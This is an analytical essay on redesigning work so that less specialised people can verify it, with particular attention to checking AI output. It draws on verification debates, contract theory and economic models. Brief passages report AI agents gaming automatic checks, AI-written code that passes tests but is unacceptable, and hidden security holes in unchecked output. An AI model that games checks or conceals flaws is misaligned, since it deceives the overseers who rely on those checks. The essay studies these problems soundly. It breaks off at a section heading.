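# Whether work can be reorganised so that people with less specialist knowledge can check it

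## What it takes to check a piece of work

Verification, or checking, means finding out whether finished work meets the required standard. An auditor does this with a company's accounts, a building inspector with a staircase, and a senior programmer with a junior colleague's code. In many fields the checker needs roughly the same training as the person who did the work. That mattered less when the work was slow and expensive to produce. AI systems now produce code, analysis and research cheaply, but judging whether the output is right often still takes specialist knowledge. Specialist knowledge here means training or experience that most educated adults lack and that takes months or years to acquire.

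An employer without enough specialists to check its work can look for more, or it can try to reorganise the work so that a less specialised person, or a machine, can check it reliably. Whether that succeeds depends on whether the reorganisation is technically possible and whether someone will pay for it. The new design may remove the need for specialist knowledge, or it may only move that need from checking each item to designing the check.

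The employer hopes to reduce the verification cost, meaning the time, wages and delay involved in checking one piece of work to a given reliability. The definition has to include reliability because anyone can check a contract in ten seconds if they are allowed to miss errors.

### A standard, the evidence and a judgement

A checker needs a standard of correctness, access to the evidence, and the ability to judge the evidence against the standard. Each of these can require specialist knowledge, and a redesign that reduces the knowledge needed for one may not reduce it for the others.

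Sometimes the standard for correct work is obvious to everybody, as with a sudoku. More often, someone has to write a specification before the check, stating what the work must do or contain to count as correct. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Suppose he outsources part of an app and receives a large chunk of C code. He wants to know that it does what he wants and has no security holes. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software or hardware meets a specification, is meant to settle both questions. Even if a machine does all the proving, someone still has to decide what it should prove. Wentworth thinks stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and he may not understand his own wishes well enough to state them.

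The evidence needed to check a piece of work may be in the work itself or elsewhere. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) separates properties whose ground truth is human judgement, which are easy to check, from those whose ground truth is out in the world, which are hard to check. For example, a reader can tell from the page whether a report on a factory is clear, but somebody has to go and look to learn whether the factory exists. Cunningham suggests that language models may be better referees than authors. If so, readers could rely less on a writer's credentials, though mainly where the evidence is already on the page.

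Sometimes nobody, not even a specialist, has the evidence needed to check a piece of work. Wentworth imagines a product built by 100 workers that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. It launches once and fails. The worker who made the "backup yellow connector widget" cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether that part caused the failure, and more training in connectors would not help.

Checking also takes judgement. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It's Erasing Any Productivity*, quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on why checking AI output is a burden. Workers must choose what to examine without knowing whether or where there is an error. They usually know when they have finished making something, but it is much less clear when they have checked enough. Errors of a given type tend to turn up in the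 same places, so an experienced checker has some idea of where to look and when to stop, but a novice with the same document and standard does not.

### Easier than doing, or easy?

Whether checking a piece of work is easier than doing it is a separate question from whether checking is easy, though people who discuss this subject often confuse the two. If a design takes a team of engineers a thousand hours and another engineer can check it in fifty, checking takes a twentieth of the time, but someone who is not an engineer still can't do it. Checking can also be easy and save almost no work. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, gives the example of retrieving one number from one table in a PDF. Most people could check the answer, but they would have to open the file and find the number again.

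Computer science has the clearest cases of answers that are much easier to check than to find. If someone is given the product of two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asked to recover them, finding the answer is practically impossible, but confirming a correct one takes a split second, as Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes the general category, NP, as the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, although finding one might take a very long time.

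Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that these examples prove little, since NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, answered that in everyday experience, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He also argued that a buyer can reject borderline cases. A buyer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is barely tall enough can ask for a taller one. Likewise, the buyer can reject any program that does not obviously halt.

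Wentworth replied that adversaries look for exactly the cases a checker will miss. He argued that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost no one would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence. Christiano responded that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough to make delegation work. He added that security holes are very hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed them out. After looking at results from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, he thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

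Wentworth thought that the lack of known counterexamples was weak evidence, because people would mostly miss such cases even if they were common. Another participant pointed out that confirming one fault does not show that there are no others.

In the 2024 post, Wentworth attributes to Christiano the stronger view that verification is generally easy, and rejects it outright. He expects that thorough research on any object in his house would reveal flaws well worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix them because buyers don't know what to look for. (Economists call a product a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it.) One reader replied that a shopper can do only a little research and wants a purchase that improves life, which a product can do despite many undiscovered flaws. That seems right, and it suggests that Wentworth and Christiano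 are partly addressing different claims. A buyer can gain from delegating whenever checking takes less effort than doing the work, and Wentworth's refrigerator example is mainly evidence against the idea that checking is easy.

The claim that checking work is easier than doing it implies that an engineer can supervise more than she could build. It does not show that someone who is not an engineer can supervise any of it, because that depends on how hard the check is for that person. Christiano's remark about faults that somebody has already pointed out gives some reason for hope, provided that someone or something competent points them out.

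### Verifier's law

Whether a task is easy to check also affects how good AI becomes at it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can check the results. The mechanism is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system makes many attempts, an automated check scores each one, and the training process adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

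1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting right from wrong.

Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one is an example with all five. Google's AlphaEvolve system made progress on this problem through a very refined form of guess-and-check. Karpathy's *Verifiability* similarly distinguishes older software, which automated what people could specify, from AI, which automates what people can verify.

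Wei's main evidence is that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks. But nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties, and Wei grants that benchmarks without them would struggle to become popular, so this is a selected sample. *Benchmarking real work* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests of software skill, which leave out tasks that are hard to grade and so probably overstate what AI can do on long projects. More direct support comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering). Its author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or even decades, if those tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. Nobody seems to have measured whether the relationship in Wei's law is proportional, so it is safer to read the law as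 a tendency.

A human checker does not need all five properties and can manage with a check that takes an hour and gives only a yes or a no. The fourth property matters to everyone, however, because most checks measure a proxy for the quality people care about. A comment on *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that many AI-written code changes passed a benchmark's tests but would not have been accepted into the project's main code.

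The most useful point in Wei's essay for redesigning work is that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition maths problem, and a checker with enough good test cases doesn't have to read the code line by line. In other cases preparation helps only somewhat. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones saves time, but a less famous name still takes work to confirm.

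*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* shows what such preparation can involve. Its author asked 12 AI models to reproduce an experiment in which two programs argue over what digit an image shows, one of them lying, while a third program judges. Each model had three attempts. The author wrote a list of 14 requirements, so that a count of requirements met could replace the vague question of whether a reproduction was faithful. On a simple pass or fail, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but the count showed steady improvement from GPT-3.5 onwards. The author adds that in 2023 the attempts were so poor that a check would have found almost no differences between them, and the task would have looked uncheckable. Still, someone who understood the experiment had to write the list, and applying it took more than clerical work, because in some attempts a single missing minus sign made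 the competing programs cooperate.

### Costly, slow and ill-defined checks

Work can be hard to verify for several reasons, which call for different remedies. *Benchmarking real work* distinguishes tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals whose achievement is hard to check. It helps to divide the second group further into tasks that are costly to check and tasks that are slow to check.

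A slow check is one that a person could do now, given enough hours. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and confirming numbers from Yang's million PDFs means opening a great many files. Money, tools and better organisation can all help. *Benchmarking real work* suggests that the time needed also depends heavily on who is checking. It predicts that an engineer who has just finished a task could grade an AI's attempt at the same task in less than 5% of the time the task took to make. This figure is plausible, though it has not been measured, and the engineer can check that quickly only after acquiring all the expertise the task requires.

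The problem with a slow check is feedback delay, the time between finishing work and learning from events whether it was right. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test. Extra staff cannot shorten those years by much, so checkers usually have to wait or accept a proxy, such as blood pressure after three months.

Some checks are ill-defined because there is no agreed standard to apply. Wentworth says he could not write down what would make a refrigerator the best one for him by his own long-term values. A mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was the best would not help him, because he could not tell whether it assumed the right values. Strategy documents and exploratory research share this problem to some extent. Before anyone can make the check easier, somebody has to decide what counts as good, and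 that decision may be the part of the job that needs the most specialist knowledge.

A task can be hard in more than one of these ways, and a dishonest producer makes all of them worse.

### Five ways to reorganise the work

Most attempts to make work checkable by people with less specialist knowledge use one or more of five methods. The simplest is to set the standard in advance, as with the answer key, the test cases and the 14 requirements. The specialist writes the standard once, and others apply it many times. Anything the standard leaves out will go unchecked, however carefully they apply it.

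Another method is to split the work into parts that people can check without understanding the whole. The CeSIA textbook treats this as desirable, though not strictly necessary, for supervising AI on tasks too complex even for experts to evaluate. Christiano has proposed an extreme version, in which a person passes subquestions to AI systems, which pass on smaller ones, until each is small enough to answer at once. Wentworth thinks this only repeats the difficulties of delegation at every level. Checking the parts separately works if correct parts add up to a correct whole, and whoever designs the split has to make sure that they do.

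A redesign can also make the producer supply evidence, so that the checker doesn't have to search for it and can reject any work submitted without it. One participant in the 2022 discussion noted that it is easy to make a number by multiplying two large primes, but very hard to recognise such a number afterwards. If the maker also has to hand over the two primes, the difficulty disappears. Cook describes mathematical certificates, which are extra information that lets a computer quickly confirm that a number is prime or that a solution is the best possible. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in their language, rest on the same idea.

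Sometimes it is easier to change the product or its surroundings than to improve the check. Another participant gave the example of websites that let users post formatted text. HTML, the code in which web pages are written, can be harmless, but it is hard to tell when it is, so most sites accept only a simpler format such as Markdown, which can do far less damage. A similar approach works for the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop. No method can answer it for every program, but a program with no loops and no recursive calls (in which a piece of code runs itself again) will always stop, and looking for loops takes little skill. The drawback is that users lose whatever the excluded designs could have done.

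Finally, a buyer can rely on a guarantee instead of inspecting the work. Some people write raw HTML for those same websites, and they are restrained largely by the prospect of losing their job or being sued. The site's owner relies on liability, the duty to bear the loss when work turns out to be wrong. The buyer needs very little knowledge for this, but it works only if errors eventually come to light, someone can trace them to the producer, and the producer can pay, so it suits Wentworth's connector badly.

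### When a redesign pays for itself

In an invented example, a specialist charges a firm €200 to check one item. The firm can spend €5,000 on a redesign, mostly for specialists to write a specification and build tests. A less specialised employee can then check each item for €15. In 2 of every 100 items, the employee misses an error that the specialist would have caught, and each such error costs the firm €2,000.

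The extra errors cost 2% of €2,000, or €40 an item on average. The saving is therefore 200 − 15 − 40 = €145 an item. Dividing the €5,000 by €145 gives about 34.5, so the redesign pays for itself from the 35th item. In general, the number of items needed is

F ÷ (S − R − m × L)

where F is the cost of the redesign, S the specialist's fee, R the cost of the new check, m the extra share of items with a missed error, and L the loss from each one.

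If an error costs €10,000 instead, the extra errors cost €200 an item. The firm then loses €15 each time it uses the new check, so no volume of work will recover the €5,000. The new check saves money on each item only if an error costs less than €9,250. Volume matters only below that figure, so a firm that handles a million items may have no more reason to redesign than one that handles ten.

The firm also has to measure the extra miss rate, which still requires the specialist. If the true rate is 2% and both checks cover the same 100 items, they will reveal two extra misses on average, but none about 13% of the time. At €2,000 an error, this uncertainty hardly matters, because the redesign saves money at any rate below 9.25%. At €9,000 an error, the redesign saves only €5 an item at a 2% rate, and a rate of 2.1% would eliminate that saving. Telling those two rates apart would take specialist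 checks on tens of thousands of items.

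## What contract theory says about making work measurable

The firm in the last example assumed that its new check would miss a fixed share of errors. In practice, the share depends on how workers and sellers change their behaviour once someone measures it and ties money to the result. Economists study this in contract theory, which deals with agreements in which one side knows something the other does not.

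### Who should do the measuring

Even the simplest trade involves some measuring. *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (Barzel, 1982) gives the example of a shopper buying oranges for juice. Weighing an orange is easy, but the shopper can't see how much juice is inside. If a seller puts mixed oranges in one bin at one price per pound, a shopper who wants only the best quarter will inspect about four for each one she buys, and later shoppers will inspect the rejects again. A seller who sorts the oranges measures each one only once. Barzel concludes that competition leads sellers to sort oranges just finely enough that shoppers stop picking through the bin.

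Buyers also have to trust the seller's sorting. A canner that keeps its peas uniform from year to year spares buyers a fresh test each season, and would damage its own brand by cheating them. By the same reasoning, if ten people rely on a report, one check that all ten trust can replace ten separate checks. Sometimes the user can check most easily. The owner of a new car finds defects just by driving it, so the manufacturer offers a warranty and lets her report them.

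Barzel also uses measurement costs to explain why firms exist. If each worker on a production line were a separate business, each would sell a half-finished product to the next. Where that product is hard to value, the buyer has to monitor the seller's materials and labour instead, and the next buyer has to monitor both earlier workers. A single employer who monitors everyone avoids this duplication. Barzel therefore expects separate firms to trade at points where output is easy to measure, and one firm to cover the steps in between. If he is right, a redesign that makes an intermediate product easy to check may also let a firm buy it from outsiders. Barzel supports the argument with casual observations and no serious tests.

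### Buyers who never find out

Someone who buys an orange finds out how good it is by eating it, but many buyers of expert services never learn how good the service was. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for such services. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, asked what would stop sellers from cheating the buyers.

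In one model, a car has a minor fault or a major one, and only the mechanic can tell which. Afterwards the owner sees whether the car runs, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. The mechanic can do too little, do too much, or do the minor repair and bill for the major one.

Under certain conditions, either liability or verifiability is enough to prevent all of this. Liability here means that the mechanic must do a repair that works. Verifiability means that the owner can see and prove which repair the mechanic did, for example by asking for the old part. This is narrower than verification elsewhere, because the owner still doesn't know whether the car needed that repair.

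Suppose the minor repair costs the garage €100 and the major one €500, and one car in four has the major fault. If owners can verify the repair, the garage can charge €150 and €550. It earns €50 either way, so it has no reason to recommend the wrong repair, and owners would distrust a garage that earned more on one repair than the other. If liability is the owners' only protection, a garage with two prices would always bill for the major repair. It therefore charges everyone €250, the average cost of €200 plus €50, and makes the most money by doing the cheapest repair that works.

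The owner doesn't need to know anything about engines in either case, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to manage with fewer specialists. But the conditions are demanding. Customers must all have the same risk of a major fault and value a working car equally, they must know the garage's costs, and they must stay with the garage that made the diagnosis. If second opinions are cheap and only liability protects owners, a rival can offer minor repairs alone for less than €250. The flat price then becomes unsustainable, and some owners pay for two diagnoses. If there is neither liability nor verifiability, the garage always does the minor repair and bills for the major one.

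The model also fits car repair better than most office work. An owner notices when a car won't start, but the buyer of a bad strategy report may never learn that it was bad, and then can't hold anyone liable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also leave out the effort that diagnosis takes. A garage that earns €50 whatever it finds has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to look very hard. This is a serious omission here because checking is mostly diagnosis.

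### Paying for the duty that can be counted

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who has several duties and decides how much effort to put into each. The employer cannot see that effort. It benefits from all the duties but can measure only some, and those imperfectly. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to what it measures. Because the bonus depends partly on luck and the worker dislikes risk, the employer has to pay extra to compensate.

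The effect of a bonus for a measured duty depends on how that duty interacts with the worker's unmeasured one. If working on one makes the other harder for her, say because she gets tired, the bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured duty. If working on one makes the other easier, the bonus increases effort on both.

Suppose an analyst drafts reports and checks them, and her employer can count the drafts but can't measure the checking. An hour of drafting is worth €30 to the employer and an hour of checking is worth €70. On a fixed wage, she spends four hours a day on each, which is worth 4 × 30 + 4 × 70 = €400. If the employer offers her a bonus for drafts, she drafts for eight hours and has the energy to check for only two, which is worth 8 × 30 + 2 × 70 = €380. She works two hours longer, but the employer gets €20 less and also owes her the bonus.

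Each extra hour of drafting has displaced half an hour of checking, so it adds €30 and loses €35. When the employer can measure only one of two duties, the best bonus rate in the model is

(B₁ − k × B₂) ÷ (1 + r × σ² × c)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured duties, k is the time lost from the unmeasured duty for each extra hour on the measured one, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and c is how quickly further effort on the measured duty becomes more costly to her. In the example the top line is 30 − 0.5 × 70 = −5, so the employer should pay no bonus at all. Counting the drafts more accurately would reduce σ² but leave the top line negative. The employer needs a measure of the checking, and a better measure of the drafting is no substitute.

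Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more extreme case, a contractor renovating a home. Care is hard to measure, the job is worthless without it, and the contractor can freely shift time between care and speed. Any bonus for finishing on time then drives care to zero, so a fixed payment is best. They suggest this is why clauses about delay are unusual in home renovation but common in commercial building, where the work is more standardised and buyers can specify and monitor its quality.

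The employer can also divide the tasks differently between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the other tasks to a colleague with weaker bonuses. The analyst would then only write drafts, and a colleague on a fixed wage would check them. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that an employer cannot always separate quantity from quality in this way. The analyst could still rush her drafts and leave more errors for her colleague to find.

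### Goodhart's law

The analyst's bonus shows Goodhart's law at work, commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Freetrade's *Workslop* applies the law to AI-written documents. A proxy tracks quality as long as people behave as they did when it was chosen, but rewarding it changes how they behave. They may neglect whatever the proxy leaves out, as the analyst did, or fake it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. AI agents game automatic checks in much the same way.

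The law has exceptions. In the multitask model, a measure can safely serve as a target if it covers everything the employer values, or if working towards it takes no effort away from the other things the employer values. A proxy can also fail when nobody has made it a target. Fahn and Li, economists at the University of Hong Kong, point out in *The Evaluation Tax* (January 2026) that length, polish and coherence used to be rough evidence of effort. AI now produces all three with little human effort, so they are much weaker evidence that the content is sound.

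### When careful work costs too much to reward

Fahn and Li think firms can respond well either by redesigning the process, so that experts put their effort into specifications, constraints and tests before the work begins, or by rewarding checking itself, for instance by promoting people who catch subtle errors. They argue that a firm that does neither will drift towards work that is easy to specify and measure, and will leave its employees with narrower jobs and less discretion.

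The process redesign and the drift can be hard to tell apart from outside because both rely on written standards. The difference seems to be that in the redesign the firm writes standards for the work it already wants, while in the drift it narrows its goals to whatever it can write a standard for. Even when the redesign goes well, Fahn and Li expect the scarce skill to become "defining what counts as correct", which moves the need for specialist knowledge to an earlier stage.

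*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) formally models why firms might stop paying for care. Some invented figures show how the model works. Careful work always produces output worth €250 a day. Careless work produces the same output on 80% of days and nothing on the others. The worker would need €50 to make up for the effort of a careful day and €30 for a careless one. The firm sees her output but not her care, and it cannot fine her for a day without output, so it pays a wage W only on days with output. She will be careful if W − 50 is at least 0.8W − 30, which means W must be at least €100.

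AI then reduces the cost of a careless day to €15, but the cost of a careful day only to €45. Both are now easier, but W must now be at least €150 because carelessness has become more tempting.

If the worker's next-best option is worth €30 a day to her, the effect on the firm is as follows.

| | Profit from careful work | Profit from careless work |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | €150 | €140 |
| With AI | €100 | €155 |

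The firm switches to careless work and gains €5 a day, while the worker's daily gain, after allowing for her effort, falls from €50 to €30. If her next-best option were worth €40, the firm would lose too, with its profit falling from €150 to €145. The firm might be unable to avoid this, since employers often can't stop staff from using chatbots.

The result depends on the assumption that AI makes adequate work easier by more than it makes careful work easier. Fahn and colleagues base this on studies of writing, customer support and taxi driving, among others. A tool that mainly made careful checking easier would narrow the gap in difficulty and lower the wage needed to secure care. The model is also mostly about people who produce things, and the paper extends it to people who check AI output only in a remark in the conclusion. The model includes only careful and careless effort. Fahn and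 colleagues interpret the careless option as a narrow, standardised job, but a standardised job with a reliable check might produce fewer errors than the job it replaced. The model gives a reason to expect worse jobs when firms cannot afford to reward care, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when firms make the work easier to check.

### Other ways to get careful checking

An employer could weaken the bonus for output, which solves the analyst's problem because she willingly checks for four hours on a fixed wage. Fahn and colleagues assume instead that a worker without incentives makes only the minimal effort. The more realistic assumption probably varies between trades, and may depend on professional pride as much as on pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can also restrict competing activities. Banning drafting in the afternoon, for example, would secure the analyst's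 time but not necessarily her attention.

The employer could also add measures of checking. *The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) proposes holding checkers to account for errors that surface later, through rework, client complaints or failed audits. With a good measure of checking, the employer could reward both duties and restore some of the bonus for drafts. But these measures arrive only after the feedback delay and miss any error that never surfaces. Counting the errors a checker catches would be quicker but would tempt checkers to report trivial ones.

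A manager can instead judge the work as a whole. Barzel, in *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs*, observes that buyers use subjective measurements in long-term relationships, whereas state-enforced guarantees need objective ones. Bester and Dahm (2014), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, study an expert whose pay can depend only on the customer's own report of how the treatment went. They find that a contract can always achieve the ideal outcome if neither side minds waiting, but in fewer cases as the two become less patient. Their customer can tell whether the problem has gone away, but a manager who wants to reward careful checking has to recognise it, which usually takes the same specialist knowledge as the checking. One such manager may still be able to supervise several checkers.

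How well this works depends on quantities that the models take as given. The analyst's bonus loses money because an extra hour of drafting displaces half an hour of checking. If it displaced 0.4 of an hour, the loss would be €28 against a gain of €30, and a small bonus would be profitable. The models can show that this trade-off exists and the direction of each quantity's effect, but not how large the trade-off is in a real office. The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite also mostly concerns direction. In the electronics industry, for instance, firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople than to use independent agents where it was hard to measure what each person sold. That fits the theory, but it does not estimate how much care a bonus displaces.

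## Models of an economy where AI produces and people check

The contract models take the amount of work to be checked as given, but cheap AI increases it. Someone then has to decide how much of the extra output to check, who should check it and when. Four papers from early 2026 model these decisions.

### Two costs and a budget

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat the economy as a long list of tasks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) For each task, they ask whether AI can do it for less than a person's wage, and whether a person can check the result for less than someone will pay for the check.

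The cost to automate a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. More computing power therefore makes every task cheaper to automate. The cost to verify it is

c_H = w × t ÷ S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the feedback delay and S is the checker's experience. The delay runs from milliseconds for an error in code to years for an investment in a new company. Experience shortens it because a practised checker can often predict how things will turn out. The verification budget, B, is the most that anyone will pay to check the task, so a check is affordable if c_H is less than B.

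Catalini and colleagues charge the checker's wage for the whole delay because, they reason, the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. This seems odd, since nobody pays an investor a full salary just to wait. The formula also treats an audit that takes 200 hours like a side effect that takes years to appear, although extra staff would help only with the audit.

The two tests sort tasks into four zones. The numbers here are invented, for an economy with 100 tasks.

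| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do it affordably | Safe industrial zone: 30 | Runaway risk zone: 30 |
| AI cannot do it affordably | Human artisan zone: 20 | Pure tacit zone: 20 |

The verifiable share is the 30% of tasks that AI can affordably do and people can affordably check. The measurability gap is the share of tasks AI can affordably do minus the share people can affordably check, which is 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points. AI can affordably do 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check, but the gap is only 10 points because the 20 artisan tasks are subtracted from those 30. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative, and that the danger comes from the runaway risk zone. In that zone, a firm can profit by using AI output unchecked, such as code that passes every test but contains a hidden security hole.

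### When the faster checker costs more

Suppose a novice earns €30 an hour and has experience of 1, while an expert earns €200 an hour and has experience of 5. If a check takes the novice t hours, it costs €30t. The expert is five times as fast but earns nearly seven times as much per hour, so the same check costs €200t ÷ 5 = €40t. If t is one hour and the budget is €35, the firm can afford the novice but not the expert. The expert would be cheaper only at a wage below €150 an hour.

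Catalini and colleagues expect pay to rise faster than speed in this way where experienced checkers are scarce. They predict that firms will then leave much of the difficult work unchecked unless failure would cost them a lot.

The example seems to favour hiring novices because experience affects only speed in this formula. The formula has no term for missed errors, so a novice given five times as long finds everything the expert would. In practice, someone who can't read a chest X-ray in one minute usually still can't read it when given five minutes.

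### Where the next checkers come from

In the model, people gain experience by doing measurable work or by practising, and it fades over time. If the amounts of work and practice stay constant, experience settles at

S = (time spent on measurable work + time spent on practice) ÷ rate of fading

Suppose a tenth of experience fades each year and people spend half their time on measurable work. Experience settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, the expert's level. If AI takes over four-fifths of that work, experience falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1. At a wage of €200, the cost of a check rises from 40t to 200t. To get back to 5, people would have to spend 40% of their time on practice that produces nothing to sell, such as simulated cases.

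Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which each firm saves money by automating its junior work, and over time fewer people have the experience to check what AI produces. They cite falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, which fits the prediction but does not show that anyone's ability to check has declined.

The result depends on keeping the wage at €200 while experience falls. If the wage also fell to the novice's €30, a check would cost 30t, less than before. The fixed wage is hard to reconcile with the earlier argument that experts are expensive because their pay rises faster than their skill. Both can hold if scarcity keeps wages high as skill declines, but the simple version of the model does not include how wages are set. It also assumes that people learn nothing from checking. A junior who checks AI output and then sees an expert's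 corrections presumably learns something, so the loss of training may be smaller than the model implies.

Experts' corrections and reviews become data for training AI to do more of their work, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. An expert who refuses to supply such data gains little, because a competitor will probably supply it instead. A firm that asks specialists to write down how they check work is asking for much the same data, so some may be reluctant to do it.

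### How liability changes the budget

So far the budget has been fixed. In an extension of the model, a firm chooses the budget that minimises the cost of checking plus the losses the firm itself bears from unchecked work. Liability increases those losses.

Suppose a firm's AI produces 1,000 items a month, of which 100 are faulty. Checking finds every fault in the items it covers, but each increase in coverage costs more than the one before. The last three columns show the firm's total monthly cost for different levels of liability per undetected fault.

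| Spending on checks | Share checked | €100 a fault | €500 a fault | €2,000 a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0% | €10,000 | €50,000 | €200,000 |
| €10,000 | 50% | €15,000 | €35,000 | €110,000 |
| €30,000 | 80% | €32,000 | €40,000 | €70,000 |
| €80,000 | 95% | €80,500 | €82,500 | €90,000 |

The firm checks no items if a fault costs it €100, half of them if a fault costs it €500, and 80% if a fault costs it €2,000. If each fault does €2,000 of damage but the firm pays only €100 of that, it still checks nothing, and other people lose €190,000 a month.

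Catalini and colleagues therefore expect expert checkers to remain in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where whoever causes a failure tends to bear the consequences. They expect less checking where the harm is spread across many people or appears late. The model also predicts that a firm will spend less on checking as its AI becomes more reliable.

Liability makes redesign more valuable, though it doesn't make any check easier. At €2,000 a fault, the firm would gain from any new method that checked 95% of items for less than €60,000. At €100 a fault, the same method would have to cost less than €9,500.

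### Is human checking a lasting bottleneck?

Catalini and colleagues argue that the limit on economic growth will be people's capacity to check what AI does. Part of this conclusion follows from their definitions. They count a check as execution once it can be measured, as when code has to pass an automated test, and reserve human verification for whatever nobody can yet measure. Suppose specialists make 100 kinds of check and then write tests that replace 90 of them. Those 90 now count as execution, so people still do all the verification, even though it covers only 10 of the original 100 kinds. The definition doesn't determine whether the checking left to people is half of the total or a thousandth.

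Another part of the result follows from what the model holds constant. As computing power grows without limit, for every task the cost to automate falls below the wage, while the budget, the wage and the delay stay fixed. AI can then do more work than people can check, because computing power lowers the cost of automating work but not the cost of checking it.

Catalini and colleagues discuss exceptions. Better monitoring tools could shorten the delay, and people can already check a mathematical proof without knowing how AI found it. AI could also do the checking, at a cost that falls with computing power, but they assume that an AI checker would share the producer's blind spots and so create false confidence. Experiments could measure how much those blind spots overlap, and if the overlap is small, much of the bottleneck disappears. They also don't calibrate the model to data, so it gives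 no estimate of how fast either cost is changing. The model is more convincing as an account of when checking would become the bottleneck than as a forecast that it will.

A redesign could change most of the quantities in the checking formula. Tests and interim evidence shorten the delay, and a simpler check may allow a lower wage. Training raises experience, and a contract that makes the seller liable raises the budget. But the formula can't represent a redesign that helps novices more than experts. Halving the delay reduces the costs in the earlier example to 15t and 20t, which leaves the novice cheaper by the same proportion as before. An answer key may greatly improve a novice's checking while saving an expert only a few minutes. The formula also leaves out the cost of preparing the answer key, even though much of the specialist's work may have shifted to that preparation.

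### Checking only the end of a chain

A firm can also save on checking by doing it less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the three middle steps, leaving the data scientist to check only the draft. This is an AI chain, in which AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last output.

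Checking is a fixed cost of the chain, because adding another step does not add another check. It does make failure more likely, and after a failure the whole chain has to run again. The expected time is

t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … )

where t is the time a person needs to set up and check one attempt, and each q is the probability that AI gets a step right.

Suppose a chain has two steps, and AI fetches the right data 95% of the time and drafts a good report from them 50% of the time. Setting up and checking an AI attempt takes ten minutes, whether it covers one step or both. A person could fetch the data by hand in eight minutes.

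| Arrangement | Expected time |
|---|---|
| AI does both steps, and a person checks each | 10 ÷ 0.95 + 10 ÷ 0.5 = 30.5 minutes |
| A person fetches the data, and AI drafts the report | 8 + 10 ÷ 0.5 = 28 minutes |
| AI does both steps, and a person checks only the report | 10 ÷ (0.95 × 0.5) = 21.1 minutes |

On its own, fetching the data is quicker by hand than with AI. The firm should still give it to AI, because that saves the person a separate step. If AI fetched the right data only half the time, the chain would take 40 minutes and fetching by hand would be better.

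All these figures assume that the person recognises every failure in the final report. If she can judge the drafting but not the data, she will accept every well-drafted report, and 5% of those will rest on the wrong data. If the two success rates were swapped, so that AI drafted well 95% of the time but fetched the right data only half the time, the formula would still give 21.1 minutes, but half the reports she accepted would be wrong. To chain steps safely, a firm needs to know which errors the person checking can still detect in the final report.

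### A less skilled overseer

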